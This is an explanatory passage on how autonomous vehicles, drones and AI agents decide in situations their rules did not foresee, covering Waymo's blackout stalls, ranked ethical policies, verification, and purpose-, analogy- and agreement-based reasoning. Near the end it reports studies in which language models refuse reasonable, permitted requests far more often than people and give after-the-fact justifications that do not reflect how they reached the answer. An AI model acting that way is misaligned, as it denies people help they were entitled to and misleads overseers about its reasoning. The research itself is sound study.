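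Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that this total includes ordinary delays in traffic, and says more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

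The city's records show that some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm, met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency reports at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two. The agency also warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

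Deferral failed here in a situation that didn't strictly need it, since the rulebook covered dark signals. Checking was sensible for a single car, because a dark junction is dangerous and an assistant normally answers promptly. But hundreds of cars asked for the same check on the same evening. If a company's staff can answer 70 requests a minute and 80 arrive, 600 cars are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach a person. A waiting car can also block others, which may then need help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that night, and suspects that companies generally are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many.

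Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request human checks less often. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark junctions with fewer checks, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. One human decision about a district replaces hundreds about separate junctions. This uses limited staff well, but it works because the cars already had a sound rule to follow. Without one, someone at the company would have to invent a rule during the emergency and send it to the whole fleet.

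Some problems also vary too much from street to street for one decision to cover them. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused service in the city in November 2026 after several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Before 2026 the public knew little about the people who answer robotaxis' questions. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) disclosed that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a specialist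 team in the United States can move a stopped car.

Those numbers come to about one person for every 43 cars, which might be more than enough or far too few. If the average car needed one minute of help an hour, 3,000 cars would keep 50 people fully occupied, and at two minutes an hour they would need 100. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how many people are needed. When San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo in March how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges, it gave no figure, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

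Members of Congress from both parties focused on where remote staff were located. Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, and his office announced plans for a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays, and reporting. Rep. Buddy Carter, a Republican, wrote to the Department of Transportation asking it to investigate the use of staff abroad (Office of Rep. Buddy Carter, 2026).

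Distance slows the connection. Waymo told Markey's office that the one-way delay averages 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. Such a delay matters much less to someone advising a stationary car than to someone steering a moving one. The waits on 20 December were long because too many cars were requesting help, not because of distance.

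The staff's knowledge of local rules is a better reason to care about location. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a driving licence from their own country, not an American one. An assistant who doesn't know American school-bus law could give a wrong answer even over a perfect connection. Markey's office asked whether that had happened in the school-bus case, but its report doesn't include an answer.

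KQED reports that a 2024 California law required companies, by 1 July 2026, to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. A dispatcher should therefore no longer spend most of an hour on hold. The limit applies only to first responders' calls, so a car's request for help could still go unanswered for much longer.

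## Choosing by ranked principles

An autonomous aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway may hit something before anyone answers a request for help, and every option it has left may cause damage. Designers can prepare for such situations by giving the machine an *ethical policy*, a list of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each. The machine then picks the option that violates them least, even in a situation nobody foresaw.

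Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), made the most explicit proposal of this kind. They designed it for the software agent that takes an unmanned aircraft's high-level decisions, and built a prototype called Ethan. It works like this:

1. Normally the agent follows plans that programmers wrote in advance and verified against the rules of the air.
2. If no plan fits the situation, or the agent has tried one and it isn't working, the agent asks a separate planner for new ones.
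3. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it risks violating.
4. The agent carries out the plan that its ethical policy ranks as least bad. If that fails, it moves on to the next.

The general policy has four principles. Harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. These principles are too abstract for a planner to apply directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Programmers therefore give each phase of flight its own ranked list of concrete outcomes to avoid.

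An earlier design for military drones, the "ethical governor", vetoed any plan that broke a constraint. Ethan may choose a plan that violates a principle if no alternative is better. That suits an aircraft in flight, because vetoing every plan would leave it with none to follow.

To compare two plans, the agent starts with the worst kind of violation. If one plan risks fewer violations at that rank, it wins, whatever it does at the lower ranks. If the plans tie, the agent moves down a rank and compares again. In symbols, let *n*ᵢ(*p*) be the number of rank-*i* principles that plan *p* risks violating, where a higher rank is worse. Plan *p* is better than plan *q* if there is some rank *i* for which

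*n*ᵢ(*p*) < *n*ᵢ(*q*), and *n*ₖ(*p*) = *n*ₖ(*q*) for every *k* > *i*.

(The paper's own definition has two clauses that come to the same thing, apart from a slip in the first, which compares a plan with itself.)

### A brake failure before take-off

In the paper's main example, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner produces three routes.

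| Route | Own aircraft (rank 1) | Airport hardware (rank 2) | People (rank 3) | Manned aircraft (rank 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | At risk | At risk | – | – |
| Turn right | At risk | – | At risk | – |
| Go straight on | – | – | – | At risk |

The agent rules out going straight on because it is the only route with a violation at rank 4, even though it violates just one principle and the other routes each violate two. It then rules out turning right, the only remaining route with a violation at rank 3. The agent turns left and probably damages itself and some lights.

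The paper's code listing for this example numbers the ranks in the opposite direction from the text, with the agent's own aircraft at 4 and the manned aircraft at 1. The listing for another of its examples uses the same direction as the text. If a programmer applied the ordering rule to the reversed numbers, turning left would score {4, 3}, turning right {4, 2} and going straight on {1}, so the agent would drive into the manned aircraft.

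The ranking does not need to be very precise. The choice would be the same if hitting a person on foot were ranked as worse than hitting a manned aircraft at taxiing speed, or if the operator valued its own aircraft above a few lights, both of which someone could argue for. The agent turns left under any ranking that puts people above hardware and the manned aircraft above both hardware and the agent's own aircraft, and few people would dispute those priorities.

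The method is also crude because Dennis and colleagues count only whether a plan risks violating a principle, not how badly. Landing in a field with one person and landing in a field with fifty each count as one violation of "do not collide with people". The result also depends on how designers divide up the principles. In another example, a drone short of fuel can land in a field with people, in a field crossed by power lines, or on an empty public road. Landing on the road and landing among the power lines both endanger critical infrastructure, at rank 4. The drone chooses the road because landing among the power lines also violates a separate rank-3 principle about hitting objects on the ground. If the designers had treated power lines only as infrastructure, the two options would have tied on these principles, and a lower-ranked principle would have decided between them.

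### A certain loss against a one-in-a-billion risk

Suppose a drone with a fault can ditch in a lake, which will certainly destroy it, or fly home, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. If the planner labels every risk, however small, ditching violates a rank-1 principle and flying home violates a rank-3 one, so the agent ditches. It would do the same if the chance were one in a trillion, because the ranking ignores probability. Dennis, one of Ethan's designers, later acknowledged this limit in a paper with Kolker and other colleagues, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023).

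An alternative is to minimise expected harm, calculated by multiplying the badness of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a death is a thousand times as bad as losing the drone, the expected harm is 1 drone for ditching and 0.000001 drones for flying home. Ditching would be the better choice only if a death were more than a billion times as bad as losing the drone, whereas a strict ranking in effect makes it infinitely worse.

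The expected-harm rule puts every kind of harm on one scale, and designers have no agreed way to do that. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scale on which an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100. Ten injuries are then as bad as one death, which most people would reject. Critics object that such sums favour majorities over minorities and ignore individual rights. The rule also needs probabilities, which are hardest to estimate in situations nobody foresaw.

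Designers could keep the ranking and ignore risks below some threshold, such as one in a million. This would save the drone, but whether a risk is acceptable would then depend on whether flights are judged separately or together. Two flights that each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million are both acceptable, while a single plan consisting of both carries a risk of about 1.2 in a million and is not. The problem grows with fleet size. If 50,000 drones each took a risk of just under one in a million every day, they would kill about 18 people a year without any of them crossing the threshold.

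Philosophers disagree about whether strict priorities can guide decisions under risk. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) argues that theories with strict priorities are in danger of becoming irrelevant to real decisions, demanding absurdly much, or producing paradoxes in which two actions are each permissible but doing both is not. The lake case is an example of the second danger, and the threshold is an example of the third. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

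Kolker and colleagues propose a different procedure, taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome, the machine checks whether anyone could fairly object to the decision in hindsight. An objection to a plan is fair if another plan could have avoided the violation and was less likely to cause it. The machine then chooses the plan that is least likely to end in a fair objection. Ditching the drone is certain to end in one, because flying home would almost surely have saved the drone. Flying home ends in one only if somebody dies, so the machine flies home.

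In the 2025 version, designers can also rank the moral considerations strictly. If they rank people's safety above the drone, Kolker and colleagues' procedure blocks the objection to ditching, because ditching is better for people's safety. The objection to flying home remains, so the procedure again chooses to ditch the drone in the lake. Giving a machine probabilities therefore doesn't solve the problem if it still ranks the considerations strictly.

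A simpler repair would keep Ethan's existing method. The designers could split "do not collide with people" into several principles according to likelihood, and rank a remote chance of a collision below the certain loss of the aircraft. The cutoffs between these principles would be as arbitrary as any threshold, but that seems better than destroying an aircraft to avoid a risk that people accept whenever they fly one.

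### What the proofs cover

An explicit policy is attractive mainly because engineers can check whether the software follows it. Dennis and colleagues used *model checking*, in which one program explores every possible run of another and tests whether a stated property always holds.

They did not check the brake failure. They checked a scenario in which a drone meets an unknown aircraft head-on. The rules of the air require it to turn right, and it does, but the intruder keeps coming. All the drone's existing plans would turn it right again, so it asks for new ones. The planner returns three:

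- turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2)
- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4)
- make an emergency landing, which risks breaking a rule about height (rank 2), hitting something on the ground (rank 3) and hitting an aircraft (rank 4)

The drone turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the drone returns to base.

The model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, and let each plan succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the chosen plan violated a principle, every other untried plan violated that principle or one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states of the program and took less than half a minute.

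These proofs do not quite show that the drone always picks the best plan. An agent that made the emergency landing while it could still return to base would pass all four published checks, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that proving further properties of the same kind would show that the drone always picks the best plan.

A more important limit is that the proofs take the ranks and labels as given. If someone had entered the ranks in reverse, the model checker could have confirmed that the agent followed its policy as it drove into the manned aircraft. The extended version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), includes the necessary qualification in its abstract that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

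The brake-failure example contains a labelling error that no such proof would reveal. The runway has lights on both sides, yet the planner lists airport hardware as a risk only for the left turn. This does no harm in the published case, because the agent avoids turning right anyway to protect the person there. If the cameras missed that person, however, the planner would list only the agent's own aircraft as at risk in a right turn, but both the aircraft and the lights in a left turn. The agent would then turn right, towards the person. With correct labels, the two turns would have tied.

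### The smart home that would not evacuate

Designers might hope to avoid such mistakes by showing the policy to the people it affects and asking them to approve it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe why they no longer think approval is enough. They had programmed a simulated smart home to reason by the *principle of double effect*, which comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. Such an action is acceptable only if:

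- the agent does not intend any bad consequence and does intend a good one
- no bad consequence is the means of achieving a good one
- the good outweighs the bad overall

There was a fire at night, and the home could switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, or do both. Its model included a few common-sense facts, such as that people can see if the lights are on or it is daytime, and that they will leave if they can see and the home tells them to evacuate. Getting everyone to safety was worth +10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because they use electricity.

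Both turning on the lights and evacuating people was worth +9, but the home rejected this plan because it used a bad consequence to achieve a good one. The lights let people see, which let them leave and reach safety. Evacuating them without the lights would have failed because nobody could find the way out in the dark.

Each line of that model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. A test in daylight would not have revealed it either, because the home would not have needed the lights. The designers disagreed about the remedy, but now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of switching on the lights. The electricity use is then a side effect that does not help anyone escape, so the evacuation can go ahead. The decision changes only because the model describes the electricity use differently.

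Dennis and Fisher conclude that such a machine needs two kinds of check. Engineers must show that the software applies its ethical theory correctly, as the proofs about the head-on encounter did. They must also test whether the theory, values and ranks are the right ones, using scenarios where people agree on the answer. One test checks that the home always evacuates in a fire. In another, Dennis and Fisher gave a drone making an emergency landing every combination of four possible sites, and confirmed that it would use a public road only if it had no empty field.

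Others have suggested comparing a machine's choices with those of human ethicists on the same dilemmas, which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) calls an "ethical Turing test". *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying formal ethical checks throughout an AI system's development, not just to the finished product. Explicit reasoning also allows a simpler kind of inspection. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a dry run for robots in nuclear stores, in which an inspector asks the robot why it can't go to a certain place and it reports which safety rule prevents it.

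All these checks work only for scenarios somebody has thought of. The evacuation test works because fire is a familiar danger. A policy could still contain similar mistakes that matter only in situations nobody has imagined.

### Simulating the consequences

Ethan's planner was a stand-in that returned plans and labels written by hand for each scenario. A real machine would have to work out the labels itself, for example by simulating each action before taking it.

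Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor that works this way and called it a *consequence engine*. It simulates every action open to the robot, predicts what will happen to the robot and to any people nearby, and scores the result for each of them as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision or 10 for falling into a hole. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine picks an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the people, even if the robot has to bump into someone to keep them away from the hole.

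Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe a test of this approach on small wheeled robots, some of which played humans heading for a hole. With one "human" in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two in danger, it saved both in 9 per cent of runs, at least one in about 58 per cent, and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on noise and on which "human" moved first.

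They then rebuilt the engine in a form a model checker could examine, and tested it on four abstract actions with every combination of possible outcomes. They proved that it would choose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action did too. But when they ran the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with two humans, one of the humans fell into the hole with a probability of about 72 per cent.

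The proof is compatible with the fall because the robot could follow the rules at every step and still end up in the wrong place. On its first move it could not yet detect that anyone was in danger, so it went to the safe square nearest its goal in a far corner. By the time it could detect the danger, the hole was often between it and the human. The engine simulated only one action at a time, so it could not predict that a harmless move might leave the robot with only bad options later.

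The governor in Bremner, Dennis and colleagues' *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* can propose its own plans as well as evaluate the actions it receives. If none of those actions would help a person who is walking towards danger, for example, it can propose intercepting them. It also records its reasoning, so that investigators can tell whether a bad decision came from a false prediction or a bad principle.

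Some consequences are hard to simulate. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that a simulator can predict collisions but is not an effective way to establish risks to someone's free will or to their privacy within a family. This may not matter much for an aircraft or a car, because most of the urgent harms are physical. A robot that helps someone at home would need other sources of evidence, and might have to ask the person what they want.

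Prediction is a problem for every method of choosing. A human pilot who failed to see the person beside the runway might also have turned right. But ranked principles tend to magnify small errors, because one wrong label at a high rank overrides everything below it. If the software mistakes a shadow for a person, the aircraft may choose a path that is certain to cause a great deal of damage to avoid the shadow.

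### Rankings with blanks in them

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, used a more flexible kind of ranking. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) score how badly an outcome violates each rule. For the speed limit, the score might be the length of time the car spends above it. For harm to people, it might be the energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Unlike Ethan, this method distinguishes between milder and more severe collisions, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least slow down as much as possible.

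They call a ranked set of such rules a "rulebook", which is narrower than the word's usual meaning. The ranking may be partial, meaning some pairs of rules are not ranked against each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

Their example is close to the case of the delivery van. A car that meets an obstacle can wait behind it, squeeze past within its lane, cross the line and leave plenty of room, or cross the line on a longer path that also leaves plenty of room. Suppose the top rule is to get past the obstacle and the bottom rule is to take a short path. The rules to stay in the lane and to keep clear of the obstacle fall between these, and neither ranks above the other. Every way of passing then beats waiting, and the shorter path across the line beats the longer one. The rules do not settle whether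 to squeeze past or cross the line.

Censi and colleagues regard that as an advantage. A regulator can fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers, or to a later decision. A company could start with an international rulebook and add local priorities for each country. They prove that ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. Adding a new rule at the top can reverse any existing preference.

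This partly answers the objection that people will never agree on a ranking. They need to agree only on the comparisons that matter, and many disputed ones may never come up. But the car still has to do something, so somebody must settle each undecided comparison before the car reaches the van. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) settles them by sorting all the rules into classes of equal priority and ranking every class. If regulators and the public leave a comparison undecided, the manufacturer's engineers will decide it, possibly without noticing that they have made an ethical choice.

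Some important comparisons are contentious. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. The car then hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which seems right if the obstacle is a fallen crate. But under a strict ranking, the car would also accept a very severe collision that was somebody else's fault to avoid a light scrape that was its own fault, unless a rule about injuries ranked above both. Many passengers might object to a car that put limiting its manufacturer's liability ahead of their safety.

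The planner built by Kolker and colleagues shows how much can depend on one such comparison. They tested it on an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who might then die without it. When they ranked the two people's interests equally, the planner chose a course that put Carla at some risk. When they ranked Carla's interests first, it chose one that put her at no risk but increased Hal's expected harm. The designers cannot calculate which ranking is correct, but making it explicit lets everyone see which one they chose, whereas a human driver's priorities usually become visible only in an emergency, if at all.

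Priorities may also need to change with the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against the traffic. In a crowded junction, behaving predictably may deserve a higher priority than usual. Changing the ranking to suit the circumstances makes it more sensible, but the car must first recognise those circumstances. A robotaxi that wrongly concluded it was in an emergency would use the wrong ranking, even if it made no mistake in applying it.

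### Principles need foresight too

If designers can't foresee every situation, they may not foresee every principle the agent needs either, and the agent ignores any harm that its principles don't cover. None of the principles in the brake-failure example concerns blocking the runway. If an air ambulance that was short of fuel were about to land there, the agent would rate a route that blocked the runway as highly as one that left it clear, provided both did the same damage otherwise.

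Defenders of this approach reply that a few general principles can cover far more situations than any list of specific rules. "Do not harm people" applied to US Airways Flight 1549 even though no checklist did. It also applies to the air ambulance, if the planner can work out that a blocked runway endangers the people on board. Designers need to foresee the kinds of things that matter, which change slowly, but they can leave the machine to deal with specific events.

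Much of the difficulty then lies in getting from general principles to concrete outcomes. Dennis and colleagues assume that designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time, though they acknowledge that contexts can overlap. If damaging lights is worse than damaging the aircraft in one context, and frightening livestock is worse than damaging the aircraft in another, an aircraft in both contexts has no way to rank damaging lights against frightening livestock.

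For unknown contexts, they suggest that a drone could get the missing information from a local software agent. On arrival, the drone would send the agent its general principles, and the agent would reply with the outcomes that count as violating them there. An airport or a hospital could run such a service, and would know things about the site that no aircraft manufacturer could. The method would not help a drone that came down in a field after an engine failure, because there would be no local agent to query.

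Designers could also have the planner flag plans whose effects it can't predict, and give "unknown effects" its own rank. The machine would then choose known damage over unknown effects, unless that damage ranked higher. A high rank for unknown effects would have been wise on Alaska Airlines Flight 261, but on US Airways Flight 1549 it might have ruled out landing on the Hudson River.

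## Reasoning from a rule's purpose, from analogy and from likely agreement

The rules a machine already follows contain a good deal of guidance about cases they don't cover, whereas designers who rank principles have to decide from scratch what matters. Someone wrote the rules for a reason, people have applied them to earlier cases, and they usually settle a conflict between people who want different things. A machine can therefore base its decision on the rule's purpose (*purposive reasoning*), on a comparison with earlier cases (*analogy*), or on what the people affected would agree to (*contractualist reasoning*).

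Aristotle gave the classic account of purposive reasoning in Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. He placed the fault in the matter, not in the law or the lawmaker. *Equity*, as he called it, means correcting the law in such a case by deciding as the lawmaker would have done if present. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

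Judges in common-law courts routinely reason by analogy. They look for earlier decisions with similar facts and try to treat like cases alike. Contractualist reasoning comes from moral theories in which the rightness of an act or a rule depends on whether the people it affects would accept it under fair conditions.

### A lane for emergency vehicles

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". It suggests that an ordinary car carrying medical staff who are needed inside might be allowed to enter, while an ambulance whose driver is making a social visit might not.

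Suppose the sign stands at a lane leading to a hospital's emergency entrance. The guards have always let ambulances in. They once let in a van carrying blood and once turned away a nurse who was late for her shift and driving her own car. The three methods then lead to different answers about who else may use the lane.

| Vehicle | Purpose | Analogy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi bringing a surgeon to an urgent operation | Enter | Unclear | Enter, then leave at once |
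| Ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend | Keep out | Enter | Keep out |
| Van bringing dinner to the night staff while the lane is empty | Keep out | Keep out | Enter |

The surgeon's taxi is urgent like the blood van, but to a guard it looks just like the nurse's car. The visiting ambulance gets in only by analogy with earlier ambulances, all of which were let in. The dinner van has nothing to do with emergencies, but the staff want their food, no ambulance is due, and it is hard to think of anyone who would object.

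Most rules have several purposes, so reasoning from purpose is less definite than it looks. The hospital may want to keep ambulances moving, keep strangers away from the doors where crews unload patients, and have a rule simple enough for a guard to apply at a glance. Letting the surgeon's taxi use the lane would help a patient, but it would also bring a stranger to the doors and make the guard decide whether to allow an exception. A purpose can also be stated broadly or narrowly. If the lane is there "to keep ambulances moving", few other vehicles qualify, but if it is there "to help people", almost any vehicle could.

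Analogy needs a standard of similarity, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. To decide whether the surgeon is more like the blood or the nurse, the machine has to identify which features matter, and the natural way to do that is to consider the rule's purpose. Past decisions still narrow the choice of standard, because it has to account for why the guards let in the blood and turned away the nurse.

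Likely agreement is the easiest of these grounds to invent. In the dinner van example, nobody asked the patients in the next ambulance what they would agree to. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so it cannot bind people who never made it. A defender can reply that imagined agreement is meant only as a way to work out what is fair. That answers Dworkin's objection about obligation, but a machine can still imagine people agreeing to things they would reject.

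The same methods apply where no rule covers the situation. The car with the toy rulebook has no rule for passing a parked van beside a solid line. It could reason that solid lines usually mark places where drivers can't see far enough ahead, and pass if it has a clear view of a long stretch of empty road. It could also consider what an oncoming cyclist would accept, which would probably include the car waiting for the cyclist to go by.

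### Fishing hooks and queues

People seem to use versions of all these methods. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied *universalisation*, which means asking "what if everybody did that?" In one story, people fish in a shared lake, and a powerful new hook goes on sale. The lake can support a few people using the hook, but the fish will die out if many do. The researchers varied how many people were interested in the hook, then asked whether it was acceptable for one person to use it.

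Participants were more likely to condemn that person when many others wanted the hook too, although one person's fishing did no more harm in that version. Children showed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that universalisation works alongside other kinds of moral thinking, such as following rules and weighing outcomes.

The result depends on how one describes the action. The lake would lose its fish if everyone used the hook, but not if everyone used it only when few others wanted to. The question is less hypothetical for a machine than for a fisherman. If one robotaxi decides that a passenger's urgent appointment justifies using the hospital lane, every robotaxi with the same software will decide the same thing, and the lane may fill up.

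Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against jumping a queue. As Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) explain in *When to Make Exceptions*, 403 people judged scenarios set in a deli, an airport, a classroom and a queue for a bathroom. One customer is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. Another has already queued for an apple and found that it was rotten. Somebody else thinks they left a jacket in the bathroom. The scenarios varied in three main ways:

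- how long the person would delay everyone else
- how badly off they would be if they had to wait
- whether jumping in defeated the function of the queue

The function of a queue is roughly to share out a service among people who have each earned it by waiting. The customer with the rotten apple has already waited, and the person looking for a jacket doesn't want the service at all. Awad and colleagues found that a rule these cases suggest, "you may jump in if you aren't asking for the main service", could not explain the variation in people's answers. People evidently also care about need and delay, so a machine would have to weigh these as well as the queue's function.

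These studies describe how people judge, and people may judge badly. They are most useful for predicting what people will tolerate or expect, which a machine working among them needs to do anyway.

### Choosing how hard to think

Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use such methods selectively. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and plenty of time. That is rarely possible, so they propose *resource-rational contractualism*, in which a system chooses from a set of easier approximations, using a more demanding one only when the extra accuracy justifies the effort.

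Asking real people, for instance through a citizens' assembly, takes the most resources. *Virtual bargaining* simulates the negotiation, using a model of what each person wants. Universalisation is a cruder simulation in which everybody follows the same policy. Precedents and rules take even fewer resources, because they store the results of earlier bargains. On this view a rule summarises what people would have agreed to in ordinary conditions, so it makes sense to reconsider what they would agree to when conditions change. The paper's example is a 10 pm noise limit on a New Year's Eve when all the neighbours have been invited to the party and want it to go on.

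One way to score an agreement *x* among *N* people is the Nash product, which multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*).

Suppose an AI agent working for a research team needs something in a protected file, and it can't reach the colleague who owns the file. The agent has three options, with invented gains for the team and the colleague:

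| Option | Team | Colleague | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open nothing, send a reminder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open the one file and tell the colleague | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Copy the whole folder | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Copying everything has the highest total, but its product is zero because the colleague gains nothing. The Nash product therefore favours options that give everybody something.

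The system then chooses the method of reasoning *m* that maximises the expected product minus *C*(*m*), the cost of using it. In the example, simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if it raises the expected product by more than its computing cost.

A technical weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the units used for gains and costs. Halving the unit doubles the cost figure, but it multiplies the product by four for two people and by 1,024 for ten. An arbitrary choice of units could therefore decide whether the system thinks hard or just follows the rule. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state the problem, and a designer could presumably repair it by fixing the scale.

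To test the idea, the researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a rule gave only the rule-breaker a small benefit, so the agent should follow the rule. In the 120 hard cases, breaking it would benefit everybody involved. The researchers prompted language models to follow rules, to simulate a bargain, or to decide first which of these methods suited the case. In a fourth prompt, they gave no advice about method.

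Following rules produced little text, which was the measure of resource use, and worked almost perfectly on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models that chose their own method came in between, mostly using rules for the easy cases and bargaining for the hard ones. The smallest model tested, o4-mini, benefited most from the prompt to choose a method.

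The near-perfect score for bargaining is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers set the right answers by working out what the parties would agree to, so a model told to reason the same way had an obvious advantage. The experiment shows that models can reason this way when asked, and can often tell when it is worth the effort. It doesn't show whether real owners of protected files would have consented. The easy cases also offered little to gain from breaking the rule, so they don't test whether a model would wrongly assume consent when it had much to gain.

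### One cent over the limit

Language models can discuss a rule's purpose or a stranger's likely objections in ordinary words, which makes these methods feasible for machines. But the models may not reason this way unless someone tells them to.

For *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), DiSorbo, Ju and Aral wrote ten scenarios in which a policy seems to forbid something reasonable. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Each scenario had six versions, and the price in this one went as high as $25. The researchers gave the scenarios to 303 Americans and, in the 2026 version of the paper, to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

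When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people bought it, while the models nearly always refused. Most people also ran a red light on an empty road to help someone who had fainted (83.3 per cent) and accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn (72.7 per cent). When a pizza chain delivered only within ten miles, 59.6 per cent of people accepted an order from 10.01 miles away, but 90.6 per cent refused one from 25 miles away. The models mostly refused both orders.

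OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Telling the models to use an ethical theory made little difference. When GPT-4o reasoned about consequences, it declined to buy the flour because the friend might be upset. When it reasoned about duties, it declined because the friend had given an instruction, and when it reasoned about virtues, it declined out of integrity. The model probably leaned towards refusing and produced reasons to match, since three independent lines of thought are unlikely to have led to the same refusal. A designer therefore can't assume that a model used the argument it gives, however good, to reach its answer.

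Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped slightly, bringing GPT-4o mini's average difference from people's refusal rates down from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. Further training on people's answers did much better:

| Average difference from people's refusal rates (percentage points) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
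| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o far more than bare answers did, even though it saw only 50 explanations per scenario. Gemini saw 303 of each and did slightly better with bare answers. Both models also improved on scenarios they had not trained on, which suggests they had learned something more general than how to answer particular scenarios. DiSorbo and colleagues checked that the models had not just learned to say yes more often, and found that they refused more often when the violation was more serious. Oddly, Gemini matched people's decisions more closely on unfamiliar scenarios than on familiar ones. The result for unfamiliar scenarios pools ten versions of the model, so some of their errors may have cancelled out.

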